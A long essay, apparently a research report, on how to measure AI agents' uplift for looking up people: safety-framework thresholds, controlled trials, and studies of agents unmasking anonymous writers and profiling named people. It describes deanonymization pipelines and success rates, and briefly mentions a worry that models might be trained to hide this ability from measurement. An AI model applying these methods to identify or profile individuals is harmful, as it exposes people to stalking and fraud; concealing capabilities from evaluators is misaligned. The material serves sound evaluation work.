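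A scale designed for weapons can underrate how much a lookup agent helps someone misuse it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European law, includes a scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The lowest tier covers models that offer minimal advantage over a search engine, such as one that "aggregates publicly available information". That is sensible for virology, where collecting papers is a small part of making a weapon. But collecting information is most of the work of finding a stranger's home, so the same scale would give its lowest score to an agent that had done nearly everything a stalker needed.

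OpenAI intends to revise its Preparedness Framework, though it has not yet replaced the definition of Critical. Most of the framework dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The changes it described mostly concern how the company monitors and contains its own models, and OpenAI still used the 2025 definition of Critical when it assessed Astra for release.

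### The severity floor

Cheaper lookup does not meet the severity criterion in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Unmasking an anonymous critic could meet the other four criteria, since the exposure can't be undone, but it harms only one person. Cheaper lookup can increase the number of victims without making any single case more severe.

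If each fraud cost its victim $136, the figure from the phishing research, it would take about 1.5 billion successful frauds to cause $200 billion in losses. The definition also leaves open whether losses from many separate crimes can be counted together.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the harm must come from a single incident. About 7.4 million frauds of $136 each would cost $1 billion, yet few people would call them one incident. Because of this requirement, the lower threshold excludes ordinary fraud more clearly than the higher one does.

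Neither floor suits government surveillance, because both count only physical harm and financial loss. A government that profiled 100 million people to identify protesters could frighten many of them into staying at home without killing anyone or causing any financial loss.

Lookup can still count as one step in a larger attack. If hackers research a power company's engineers to cut off a city's electricity, the blackout might reach the floor, and the research might be one of the bottlenecks that the cyber threshold covers. An evaluation built on that case would test how well an agent profiles engineers at work, but it would provide little evidence of how well the agent finds someone hiding from a former husband.

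Other developers' policies also focus on extreme harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared twelve developers before the 2026 revisions, found that they shared the idea of setting thresholds where a capability would pose severe risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* sets misuse thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In 2025, the company sharpened its threshold definitions to pick out threats that "warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies" (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, it added a new type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, but only in certain domains.

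Anthropic's policy is about catastrophic harm too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. One recommendation is that developers give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. This tests for added risk, but only of catastrophes. The latest threshold change that Anthropic lists, from May 2026, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons.

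The EU's AI Act can more easily cover privacy harms, because it defines systemic risk partly by effects on fundamental rights and sets no minimum number of deaths. But OpenAI's framework, which also serves as the company's public summary under the EU's code of practice, has four categories: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. An agent that found people's home addresses would not clearly belong in any of them.

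OpenAI defends the high floor by saying it gives the worst risks the attention they deserve, and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms. The consequences of crossing a threshold also support a high floor. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and at the Critical level OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Halting development because a model had become better at finding addresses would be hard to justify.

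OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. A developer could say the same about lookup, since a law restricting data brokers might protect more people than one company's safeguards. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the argument about persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society has to respond, but objected that developers need to track risks "long before they become problems".

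Leaving an area out of the framework also affects what the public learns, which strengthens Mowshowitz's objection in the case of lookup. OpenAI promises to publish test results for its tracked categories with each major release. Outside those categories, it may refuse to help stalkers without ever measuring how much help its model could give them.

A high floor is a reasonable rule for halting a release but a poor one for deciding what to measure. OpenAI already has Research Categories for capabilities that miss its criteria but might contribute to severe harm, and it commits to developing tests for them. Lookup would fit there because of its role in large cyberattacks. Including it would at least produce a measurement, though it would not guarantee strong safeguards, since *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague" even for the tracked areas.

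### Trials with an internet-only arm

Biologists have done the most to work out how to run such a measurement on people. In 2024, RAND and OpenAI each compared people who had only the internet with people who also had a language model, and neither found a statistically significant gain. Those trials tested planning and finding information at a desk, so they could not show whether anyone would manage the laboratory work.

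*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) reports a laboratory version of the comparison. The researchers gave 153 novices a four-hour course on using language models, then randomly assigned them to the same two arms. The participants had 156 hours to work on tasks that together model how someone makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no protocols and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which arm a sample came from.

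Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2%). This result doesn't rule out a benefit from AI. The researchers had chosen the trial's size expecting 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

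Other measures favoured the AI group, and counting only the participants who finished would have missed most of these differences. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier, which was a significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed the step.

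The percentages do not apply to lookup. The novices struggled partly because they lacked manual skill, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Looking up an address involves no manual work such as keeping cells alive. Finding the information is the whole task, so the desk trials of 2024 are a closer match in that respect.

The controls carry over to a lookup trial with some changes. An evaluator can copy the random assignment, the shared training, the success criteria set in advance and the use of judges who don't know which participants had the AI. The models in the original trial ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests, and a lookup trial also needs a version that won't refuse. Otherwise the results would reflect the model's safeguards as well as its capability.

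Keeping AI out of the internet-only arm is harder when the task is lookup. Four of the 76 people in that arm admitted to using AI occasionally, despite firewalls meant to block it. Search engines now summarise pages with AI, and a people-search site may use AI to build its files without telling customers. A workable rule would block anything that searchers can give instructions to and allow services that sell a finished file.

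The biology trial barred participants from contacting other people, which kept novices from getting expert help. In a lookup trial, the same ban keeps the work within the definition of OSINT and stops participants from bothering strangers. But a real stalker may call the victim or a relative under a pretext, much as a subcontractor in the Amy Boyer case called Boyer herself. The internet-only arm will therefore understate what some stalkers can do without AI, and the trial will overstate what the agent adds for them.

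### How the time limit decides the result

The 156 hours in the biology trial were a practical choice. In a lookup trial, the time limit can determine what evaluators conclude. Suppose they ask people to identify the owners of anonymous accounts, with and without an agent, and record how many searches succeed. The figures in this example are invented.

| Measure | Without the agent | With the agent | Advantage |
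|---|---|---|---|
| Success within 2 hours | 10% | 60% | 6 times as many successes |
| Success within 40 hours | 55% | 62% | 1.13 times as many successes |
| Time to reach 55% success | 40 hours | Under 2 hours | More than 20 times as fast |

The agent and the searchers are the same in every row. A company that allowed two hours would report a large uplift, while one that allowed a working week would report almost none.

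The pattern is easier to see in symbols. Let S₀(t) be the share of searches that succeed within t hours without the agent, and S₁(t) the share with it. Uplift at a fixed time is

U(t) = S₁(t) / S₀(t).

Some accounts contain too few clues to identify, so both shares eventually level off. If the agent only speeds up work that a patient person could do, they level off at about the same height and U(t) approaches 1. A long time limit therefore hides almost all of the speedup. If U(t) stays well above 1 however long people search, the agent is identifying accounts that they would have missed.

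A very short time limit, by contrast, can make a faster search look like a new capability. If nobody can identify an account in five minutes without the agent, S₀ is zero and the ratio is infinite. That would trigger Vaccaro and colleagues' flag for a novel capability, even if the agent is only doing in five minutes what a person does in three hours.

The time limit should depend on how long the attacker would search. A fraudster with a long list has time for a few minutes per target, somebody angry at an anonymous critic might spend an evening or a weekend, and a stalker may search for weeks. An evaluator should set a limit for each type of attacker before seeing any results, because afterwards it is too easy to choose the limit that gives the preferred answer.

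An even better option is to record when each search succeeds and publish the full curve of successes over time, as Hong and colleagues did for their laboratory tasks. Readers can then apply any time limit they like. This is expensive because some people have to search for the full time allowed. Fifty searches of 40 hours each would take 2,000 hours, or $100,000 at $50 an hour. Evaluators could save money by stopping most searches after a few hours and letting a randomly chosen fifth run for the full 40.

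Evaluators also need to specify whether they are counting the agent's running time or the user's time. An agent that works overnight takes eight hours to finish but perhaps five minutes of its user's attention. A user with 500 names to check cares mostly about those five minutes, while one trying to find a victim before a court hearing the next morning cares about the eight hours.

### Measuring the cost of the same result

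The last row of the table turns the comparison around. It fixes the success rate and asks how much time each group needed to reach it:

R(s) = t₀(s) / t₁(s),

where t₀(s) and t₁(s) are the hours needed to reach a success rate of s without and with the agent. This suits lookup better, because the claim under test is that the same result has become cheaper.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in hacking in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, written for Google DeepMind. They think the main cyber risk of frontier AI is that it sharply reduces the time, money or skill needed for stages of an attack that used to demand a lot of them. They distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous.

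To find which stages of an attack take the most work, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's security experts about repeating 13 famous attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware and the Equifax data breach. The experts estimated how many days each stage would take a hacker of median skill at Google working without AI. Because each attack had already happened, the outcome was fixed and the estimates measured only effort. The researchers called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources.

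Reconnaissance, the stage in which attackers research their target, was a bottleneck in seven cases. It took 19.2% of the resources on average and cost $44,800, which is about a month of one expert's work at the $500,000 salary the study assumed. The same month of work by a criminal earning a tenth of that salary would cost $4,480, so evaluators should record hours and skill first and choose a wage later. The figures are experts' estimates from case descriptions, and research on a company's network is different from research on a person.

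The study measured the AI model differently, by its success rate within a fixed number of steps. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental model now long outdated, had 30 steps to solve each of 50 hacking challenges. It solved 11 of them, and its success rate on information gathering was about 11%. These results don't show how far the $44,800 would fall. Rodriguez and colleagues propose a "cost differential score" to connect the two measures, based partly on time to completion, but they don't report one in dollars. To get one, an evaluator would have to give the model the same task as the experts and let it run until it reached the same result.

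If the evaluator fixes the success rate and compares times, the result depends on the rate chosen. In the invented example, the unaided searchers never reach 60% within 40 hours, so at that rate the trial can only show that the agent is at least 20 times faster. Their success rate might also level off below 60% however long they searched, in which case the agent has a real advantage in ability. Choosing a rate that both groups reach comfortably avoids this problem, but the trial then doesn't measure performance on the hardest cases.

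The comparison also has to account for accuracy. A searcher who names someone after ten minutes on weak evidence will look faster than one who spends an hour checking. If 70% of the agent's identifications are correct and 95% of the investigators' are, the agent's speed partly reflects a lower standard. Evaluators can require the same precision from both, or add the time a person needs to check the agent's answers to the agent's total.

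### Choosing the people and the tools

No single group of searchers can represent everyone the effort of lookup used to stop. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write a specific scenario with a named type of attacker, then look for the stages where AI would be necessary or give a significant advantage. Four comparison arms cover most lookup scenarios.

| Comparison arm | What it shows | How it can mislead |
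|---|---|---|
| Novice with a search engine | Whether people who lacked the skill can now do the search | Beginners improve quickly, so an untrained group may exaggerate the agent's value |
| Skilled investigator with the usual tools | How much work the agent saves, and whether it finds anything an expert misses | Most stalkers and fraudsters are less skilled, so the result may understate what they gain |
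| Ordinary searcher with money for brokers and older software | Whether somebody already sells the same result | A tiny spending allowance makes the agent look better |
| The same searcher with the previous AI model | What the new release adds | A series of small gains can look harmless |

Evaluators can easily forget to include a comparison group with money to spend. An address that takes a novice six hours to find may cost a few dollars from a people-search site. If the group using the agent can spend $3 per target on computing, the comparison group should be able to spend at least $3 per target on data brokers' records. Money will probably make little difference for an anonymous account, because brokers don't sell the identity of the account's owner.

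Whichever arm an evaluator chooses, the same kind of person should also do the search with the agent. Comparing a novice who has an agent with an expert who doesn't shows whether the agent can replace training, but it doesn't measure uplift for either of them. Running the agent with nobody helping it is also useful, because a person may get less out of an agent than it could deliver alone. In the biology trial, novices struggled to get accurate answers about assembling DNA, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. A more practised user may get more out of an agent.

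Some people are much easier to find than others, so searches with and without the agent should cover the same targets. With 20 targets, half the searchers could use the agent on ten of them and work without it on the other ten, while the remaining searchers do the reverse. Everyone would then search both ways, and nobody would search for the same target twice. Whether each searcher starts with or without the agent should be random, because people may pick up the agent's methods by watching it work. Thirty searchers would complete 600 searches this way, but the analysis has to account for having sampled the skills of only thirty people.

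### When the comparison moves

Comparing the agent with the previous model is harder because models improve every few months. Suppose identifying an account took 40 hours in 2021, a rival's model has already reduced that to four hours, and a new model takes three. The new model is about 13 times faster than the 2021 baseline but only 1.3 times faster than the rival's model. Both figures are correct, and a developer will be tempted to quote the smaller one.

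The smaller figure measures marginal risk, the risk that one release adds to what is already available. The argument for using it is that if anyone can download a model that does the search in four hours, withholding the three-hour model will protect few people. The argument against it is that every developer can make the same excuse. As with the tenfold rule for surveillance, small reductions in search time could add up to a huge one without any company ever reporting a dangerous capability.

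OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* keeps the two measurements separate. Its biological threshold uses a fixed 2021 baseline, so a competitor's release doesn't affect whether a model meets it. The company considers marginal risk afterwards, when it decides on safeguards. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also disclose the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Lookup evaluations could likewise use the fixed date to judge the capability and the current market to decide how to respond.

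It is hard to hold the comparison to a fixed date. A searcher in 2026 can't use the internet of 2021, because pages have disappeared, new leaks have appeared and AI systems have written much of the newer material. The internet-only arm of a current trial measures what people can do today with AI blocked, which may be better or worse than what they could do in 2021. The AI arm can also change during a trial. In the biology study, the researchers added new models as companies released them, so participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through.

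One solution is to measure the human searchers once, save the pages they used and test every later model on the same targets. This makes the results comparable, but a model may learn the answers if the pages or solutions are in its training data. Rodriguez and colleagues used unpublished challenges for this reason, but that is difficult when the material is real people's public posts.

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest another solution, which is to track the cost of an evolving "basket of cyber goods", much as statisticians track the price of a basket of shopping to measure inflation. An evaluator could compare each model with the one before it and multiply the results. If four releases in a row each cut the search time by 40%, the search takes 0.6⁴ of the original time, or about 13%. That is nearly eight times faster, though no release was even twice as fast as the last. Errors multiply too,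 so if every comparison overstated the speed-up by a fifth, the total after four releases would be about twice the true figure. The evaluator therefore needs to check the running total against human searchers from time to time, using new targets.

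## Testing whether an agent can identify an anonymous writer

An evaluator testing whether an agent can unmask anonymous writers has to know who the writers are without exposing anyone who wants to stay hidden. In a February 2026 study, Lermen and colleagues handled this mainly by testing on people who had already revealed their identities. The study includes a realistic search of the open web and a more controlled test that shows which part of the work language models improved.

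### Searching the open web

The researchers collected 338 Hacker News users whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised what each user had posted and removed names, account handles and anything else that directly identified the person. The agent received only this summary and had to search the web to work out whom it described.

The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, for a precision of 90%, and gave no name for almost all the others.

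Results on Reddit varied more. Among 25 people who posted in academic communities, the agent identified 13 and misidentified five. Among 36 who had asked for career advice, it identified nine and misidentified one. Lermen and colleagues suggest that the career posts contained less identifying information because many of these users had written only about general software topics.

The open-web test resembles a real attack, but it is hard to learn much from. It produces only one precision figure and one recall figure, which don't show how many people the agent would still identify if it had to be more certain of each name. The test also relies on a search engine whose workings the researchers could not inspect, and the engine may account for some of the agent's success.

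### A test in four stages

The controlled test ran in the opposite direction, from a known person to an anonymous account, as a stalker's search might. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News.

A language model first extracted a short biography from each account's posts. Software then turned every biography into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and retrieved the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile. A cheaper model picked the most likely match from the 100, or none, and a stronger model compared that account with the profile in detail and gave a confidence score. The researchers set a minimum score for accepting a match.

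For comparison, they adapted the Netflix method to 332 professional attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. The table shows recall at three levels of precision.

| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
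| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The classical method ranked the right account first for about 5% of people, but it provided no reliable way to distinguish those correct matches from its mistakes. Search alone had the same problem to a lesser degree. Adding reasoning helped partly by finding the right account when it was on the shortlist but not at the top, and partly by identifying which matches to trust.

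The jump in recall from 4.4% to 45.1% is the most striking result and the least stable. Search alone found about 43 people at 99% precision. One wrong name among 44 would have lowered precision to 97.7%, so the 4.4% depends on where a single mistake fell in the ranking. The 45.1% figure includes at most four wrong names, and the paper's separate test of pool sizes gives 33.0% for what seems to be the same setting. Reasoning roughly doubles recall at 90% precision, which is a safer figure to quote because the threshold there depends on more mistakes.

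The comparison also understates the role of language models in one respect. The classical method needs attributes to match but can't extract them from prose, so the researchers used a language model to extract them from the Hacker News posts.

### Why film discussions gave so much less away

Lermen and colleagues also tried to match Reddit users by their opinions about films. They took 9,781 people who had posted both in the main film community and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated the two sets of posts as if they came from different accounts. With reasoning, the system found 8.5% of the matches at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99% precision. The classical method found none at 99% precision.

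The Reddit data was harder to match than the data in the Netflix study, in which eight ratings with dates singled out nearly everyone. The Reddit users had mostly not given ratings, so a language model had to guess a score from the tone of each comment and estimate a date. People also tended to mention few of the same films in both places, and nearly half had only one in common.

| Films mentioned in both sets of posts | Users | Recall at 90% precision |
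|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

The film profiles also left out employers, cities and schools, so even a very capable model couldn't use these clues, which helped a lot in identifying people in the LinkedIn test.

Language models add less when the clues are already organized in a table. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested agents on the original Netflix task. With eight known ratings, GPT-5 linked 99.0% of the records and the classical method linked 98.3% to 98.8%, depending on its settings. With only two ratings, GPT-5 linked 79% and the classical method 56% to 60%, but Claude 4.5 averaged 53%. Agents can now also work from ordinary writing, so an evaluator who tested them only on tabular data would wrongly conclude that they had changed little.

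### Knowing the right answer

The Hacker News tests used accounts whose owners had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, with the identifying details removed. The correct identities were therefore certain, and the tests exposed nobody. But people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and they may have freely mentioned their employer and home town for years. A reader of Lermen and colleagues' summary raised this objection on a web forum, and the paper concedes it.

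The score also depends on what the evaluator deletes. Lermen and colleagues removed personal websites and the names of software projects that pointed to one owner, but kept employers, hobbies and the names of colleagues. Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect of such choices in *AgentDoxx*, using 143 interview transcripts that at least one model had already identified. Twelve set-ups, most with web search, identified 75% of them on average. After standard software masked the named people, places and organisations, the average was 62%. When Wen and Li instead deleted phrases marked as risky by a small model trained on records of earlier attacks, the average was 35%.

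In their other approach, Lermen and colleagues split each user's history in two and had the system match the halves. They did this with the film fans and with 5,000 Reddit users, whose comments they divided by date, leaving out a year in the middle so that the halves would not discuss the same events. On the split by date, the full system found 67% of matches at 90% precision and 38% at 99% precision.

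Splitting works for any busy account, including those whose owners never revealed their names. But the two halves come from one person using one account in much the same way, whereas someone with a secret second account may behave differently on it. The researchers also required at least 100 comments on each side of the gap, so the result provides little evidence about people who post rarely.

Part of the success on the split by date came from ranking the proposed matches. A model compared the matches in pairs and judged which was more plausible, and thousands of these comparisons produced a ranking of all the matches. This raised recall at 99% precision from 20% to 38%. Ranking needs a large batch of targets, so it would suit someone unmasking a whole forum but not someone pursuing a single critic.

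Wen and Li instead had a model write 822 fictional interviews about the working lives of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. Human judges could not tell these from real interviews, guessing correctly 49% of the time. The evaluators know who each interview is about, and the test uses nobody's private words. But the details in each interview came from web pages about the person, so a search is more likely to find that person.

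In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing identification on people who expected anonymity. They used 15,136 confidential reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine-learning conference. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and already had the reviewers' names, so he ran those experiments himself and shared only totals with the others. Few evaluators will have such records, and academic reviewers publish far more under their own names than most people do.

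### Which errors carry over to real accounts

Lermen and colleagues expect their recall figures to be too high for real anonymous accounts, because careful writers leave fewer clues. They think the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over, because a well-calibrated system should respond to fewer clues by declining to answer rather than guessing more often.

Their own results only partly support this. The agent named the wrong person for 7% of the Hacker News users, 3% of the career-advice group and 20% of the academics. The Reddit groups are too small to support firm conclusions, but they give no reason to assume the rate is constant.

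Precision measured in the test would not carry over to more careful people. Suppose the agent tried 338 people who were more careful, found only 10% of them and still named 25 wrong people. With 34 right names and 25 wrong ones, its precision would drop from 90% to 58%. A stricter threshold protects against this. In the LinkedIn test at 99% precision, the system named about four wrong accounts in 987 searches. If recall fell from 45% to 5% and the number of wrong accounts stayed the same, precision would still be about 92%. An evaluator who wants a result that holds outside the test should therefore also report results at the strict threshold, even though they are unstable.

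A careful writer might also plant false clues. Wen and Li simulated this by replacing true details in the 143 transcripts with plausible false ones. Average accuracy fell to 34%, but several models identified the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and kept the right candidate.

### Interviews without an answer key

Some tests have used people whose identities the researchers did not know. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about the use of AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) picked out 24 scientists who had discussed published work in their interviews, then used an agent to look for the publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

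The agent reported very high confidence in seven cases. Li compared the transcripts with the publications by hand and accepted six of the matches. Matching a transcript to a publication does not always identify the speaker, because a paper, unlike a dissertation, can have several authors.

When Li told Anthropic, the company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li noted that the script for the general workforce interviews included a promise that nothing people said would be "personally attributed" to them.

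Lermen and colleagues' agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists and gave names for 11. Two of the names did not fit the transcripts, which left nine probable identifications. The researchers describe this as 50% more than Li found, but they also attempted more interviews. The rates of probable identification were similar, at 27% for Lermen and colleagues and 25% for Li. In both studies, the people who ran the attack also judged whether it had worked, and they could not ask the scientists to confirm.

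Wen and Li replaced some of that judgement with repetition. They ran an agent on all 1,250 interviews and got 124 confident answers, though in 60 of these the agent had found Anthropic's dataset instead of a person. They repeated the promising cases and kept a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs. That left 43 people, or 3.4% of the total. Repetition filters out lucky guesses, but it doesn't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

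The best models identified the speaker in 47% to 48% of Wen and Li's fictional interviews. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the one for real interviews, which went to an older, smaller model and had to pass the stricter check. Still, a gap that wide fits Lermen and colleagues' warning that tests with known answers can overstate recall. Results for the fictional interviews also varied by profession. On average, the models confidently and correctly named about half of the professors but only 6% of the actors, whose film credits overlap with those of many colleagues.

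### Memory and the search engine

A model may have read a test account during training, along with the link that reveals its owner. That would invalidate the test, because a real anonymous account has no such link. The model may instead know a lot about the person from other sources, but that knowledge would help a real attacker too.

Lermen and colleagues suspect that Hacker News and Reddit are in most training data but LinkedIn profiles are not. Their results improved when the models reasoned for longer, which they take as some evidence that memory alone can't explain the models' success.

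That second argument now looks weak. Desai and colleagues gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. They asked Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, to name the people behind Reddit comments. For users the model described as a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at low reasoning effort to 38% at the maximum, so longer reasoning can evidently help a model recall information.

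Their study better separates the two kinds of memory. The ICML reviews had never been public, so no model could have learned who wrote them, yet Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 55% of cases. It also named the user behind 31% of Reddit comments posted after its training data ended. The models were using what they had learned about the writers. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the author of 92% of short stories by authors it said it knew well and none of the 91 by authors unknown to it.

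An evaluator can easily check whether a model needs search to identify someone by rerunning the test with the search tool switched off. When Wen and Li did this, three open-weight models still identified the person in 15% to 28% of the fictional interviews. The order of events in the search logs is also informative. Sometimes a model searched for the person's name before it had appeared in any result, so the model was confirming a guess. When rerun without search, two of the models still got about 80% of those interviews right, but only 18% to 25% of the interviews where the name had first appeared in the search results.

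Wen and Li gave every model the same search service and a limit of ten searches. In the logged runs, the models identified the person 91% of the time once the right name appeared in the results, but no model's searches returned that name for more than 53% of the interviews. A better search engine might therefore raise the score without any change to the model.

Search can also reveal the answer. Wen and Li blocked results from the Reddit forum where their subjects had introduced themselves. Lermen and colleagues do not report blocking the Hacker News profiles that contained the LinkedIn links, though their agent worked from a summary and had no username or quotation to search for. Desai and colleagues found a leak in their own set-up when a command-line version of Claude, explaining who had written a text, quoted the email address of the account holder, who was the author. To avoid this,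 they ran most of their tests through a plain programming interface.

### Cheaper than an investigator, or better?

Whether the result counts as cheaper lookup depends largely on Lermen and colleagues' claim that language models do more to reduce cost than to exceed human ability. They write that the agent does in minutes what "could take hours for a dedicated human investigator", and the abstract in the listing for ICLR, another machine-learning conference, repeats the point. But no human investigator took part in the study. The 0.1% in the comparison is the result for older software, and the paper doesn't show how many of the 338 people a human would have found, or how quickly.

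The agent identified 67% of the users at $1 to $4 a profile. Suppose an investigator charges $50 an hour and spends three hours on each account, or $150 per account. The agent would be far cheaper, but the published results don't show whether it would also identify more users. It would do better than an investigator who identified 30% of them, as well as one who identified 67%, and worse than one who identified 90%.

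The claim is most plausible for the open-web test, where the agent followed the kind of clues a person would. It is harder to apply to the LinkedIn test, because reading 89,000 accounts for one minute each would take nearly 1,500 hours per target. A person would have to search some other way and might never find the right account. The paper itself concludes that language models allow attacks "that would not have previously been possible" because the data lacked structure. That is true of automated attacks and may be true of some manual ones.

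Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and data to prevent misuse, so nobody outside the team can rerun the tests exactly. The general design has independent support, though. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (2026) describes a system that also uses embeddings to cut a pool of up to 100,000 texts to a shortlist and then has a language model compare the candidates. The system picked out peer reviews by the same author from pools of thousands.

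Newer models make the claim about cost less convincing for people who have written a lot online. An investigator with one Reddit comment and no internet access usually could not identify the writer, but Fable 5.2 often did. The model supplies knowledge as well as labour, since no investigator remembers the writing of thousands of strangers. The ability is also growing quickly, from 17% of comments correctly attributed by Opus 5.5 to 31% by Fable 5.2, released less than two months later.

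Informal tests earlier in the year had given conflicting results. In the discussion of *Claude knows who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one user reported four successes and four failures with Claude Opus 4.7, and thought the model had succeeded by recognizing familiar topics rather than writing style. Readers of a reply, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, were also divided. One worried that Anthropic might be training its models to hide the ability, which would protect dissidents but make it harder to measure. Differences in how much each person had published could explain much of the disagreement, even if the models were hiding nothing.

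Paying people to attempt 50 of the 338 accounts in the Hacker News test would cost at most $7,500, at up to three hours per account and $50 an hour. For recognition from a single text, the fairest comparison is with people who know the field. Desai and colleagues have 398 suitable reviews, which four of them and two doctoral students contributed from their own files. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 56% of these. Other researchers in the same field could try to name the writers, first from memory and then with a search engine.

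## Testing whether an agent can profile a person from a name or a photograph

A fraudster or stalker often already knows the target's name and wants to learn more about them. Unlike a test of whether an agent can name an anonymous writer, a profiling test has no single right answer, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as a fact, which facts matter and how to find out what the agent missed.

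### A hundred facts from a name and a workplace

Chen and colleagues sort what an agent can learn about someone into three tiers. Direct information, such as an email address, is stated on a page. Inferred information requires reasoning from a single source. For example, a remark about a television programme someone watched after school can reveal their age. Aggregated information has to be pieced together from several sources. One volunteer, for instance, had posted from cafés near work, from another city at weekends and from expensive restaurants in both places. The agent worked out the volunteer's weekly journey, the location of the family home and a rough income, and the volunteer confirmed all three.

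The subjects of the main experiment were 30 first authors from a computer science conference, who had agreed to take part. The agent received only each person's name and main affiliation. Three PhD students did the same task for comparison. In a second study, 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds checked their own profiles.

| Searcher | Subjects | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
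|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD students | Authors | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | Authors | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Authors | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | Authors | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | Volunteers | 68 | 92% | 6 minutes |

The headline result of over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3 combines different runs. The price is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes. The runs that took less than 10 minutes used other models, for which the paper gives no price, and GPT-4o refused 30% of the requests. $3 probably overstates Gemini's cost. The agent used about 565,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per person, which would cost $2.83 if it had written all of them. Tokens that a model only reads cost about an eighth as much, and an agent that searches the web mostly reads.

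The software around the model strongly affected how many facts it found. With ordinary web search and reasoning, GPT-4o found about nine facts per person, and 92% of them were correct. Inside Chen and colleagues' agent, it found 70 at the same accuracy. An evaluator who tested only the chat product would have missed most of the facts the model could find.

The human comparison is weaker. The paper calls the PhD students "human experts", but they were computer scientists, not investigators. The evaluators also counted facts at the smallest detail they could check, and a person is less likely than a machine to write down a hundred small facts. The sixfold gap between the students and the best runs may partly reflect this difference in note-taking.

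### What the agent missed

Two annotators checked every fact the agent returned and removed duplicates, which measures precision. The study does not measure recall, because nobody compiled a full list of the public facts about each person. Chen and colleagues define the agent's goal as covering everything discoverable about the target, but the "coverage" in their results is only the number of facts and pages the agent returned.

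The precision figures may depend on who checks the profiles. With GPT-4.1, the agent's precision was 79% when annotators checked the authors' profiles and 92% when volunteers checked their own. Both the subjects and the checkers changed, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Volunteers can confirm facts that a stranger can't, but they may also accept a fact that is only nearly right.

Accuracy in some categories was also well below the average. Gemini got 93% right overall but only 59% on core identity, which covers name, ethnicity, sex and age. GPT-4.1 got only 21% right on personality, values and beliefs.

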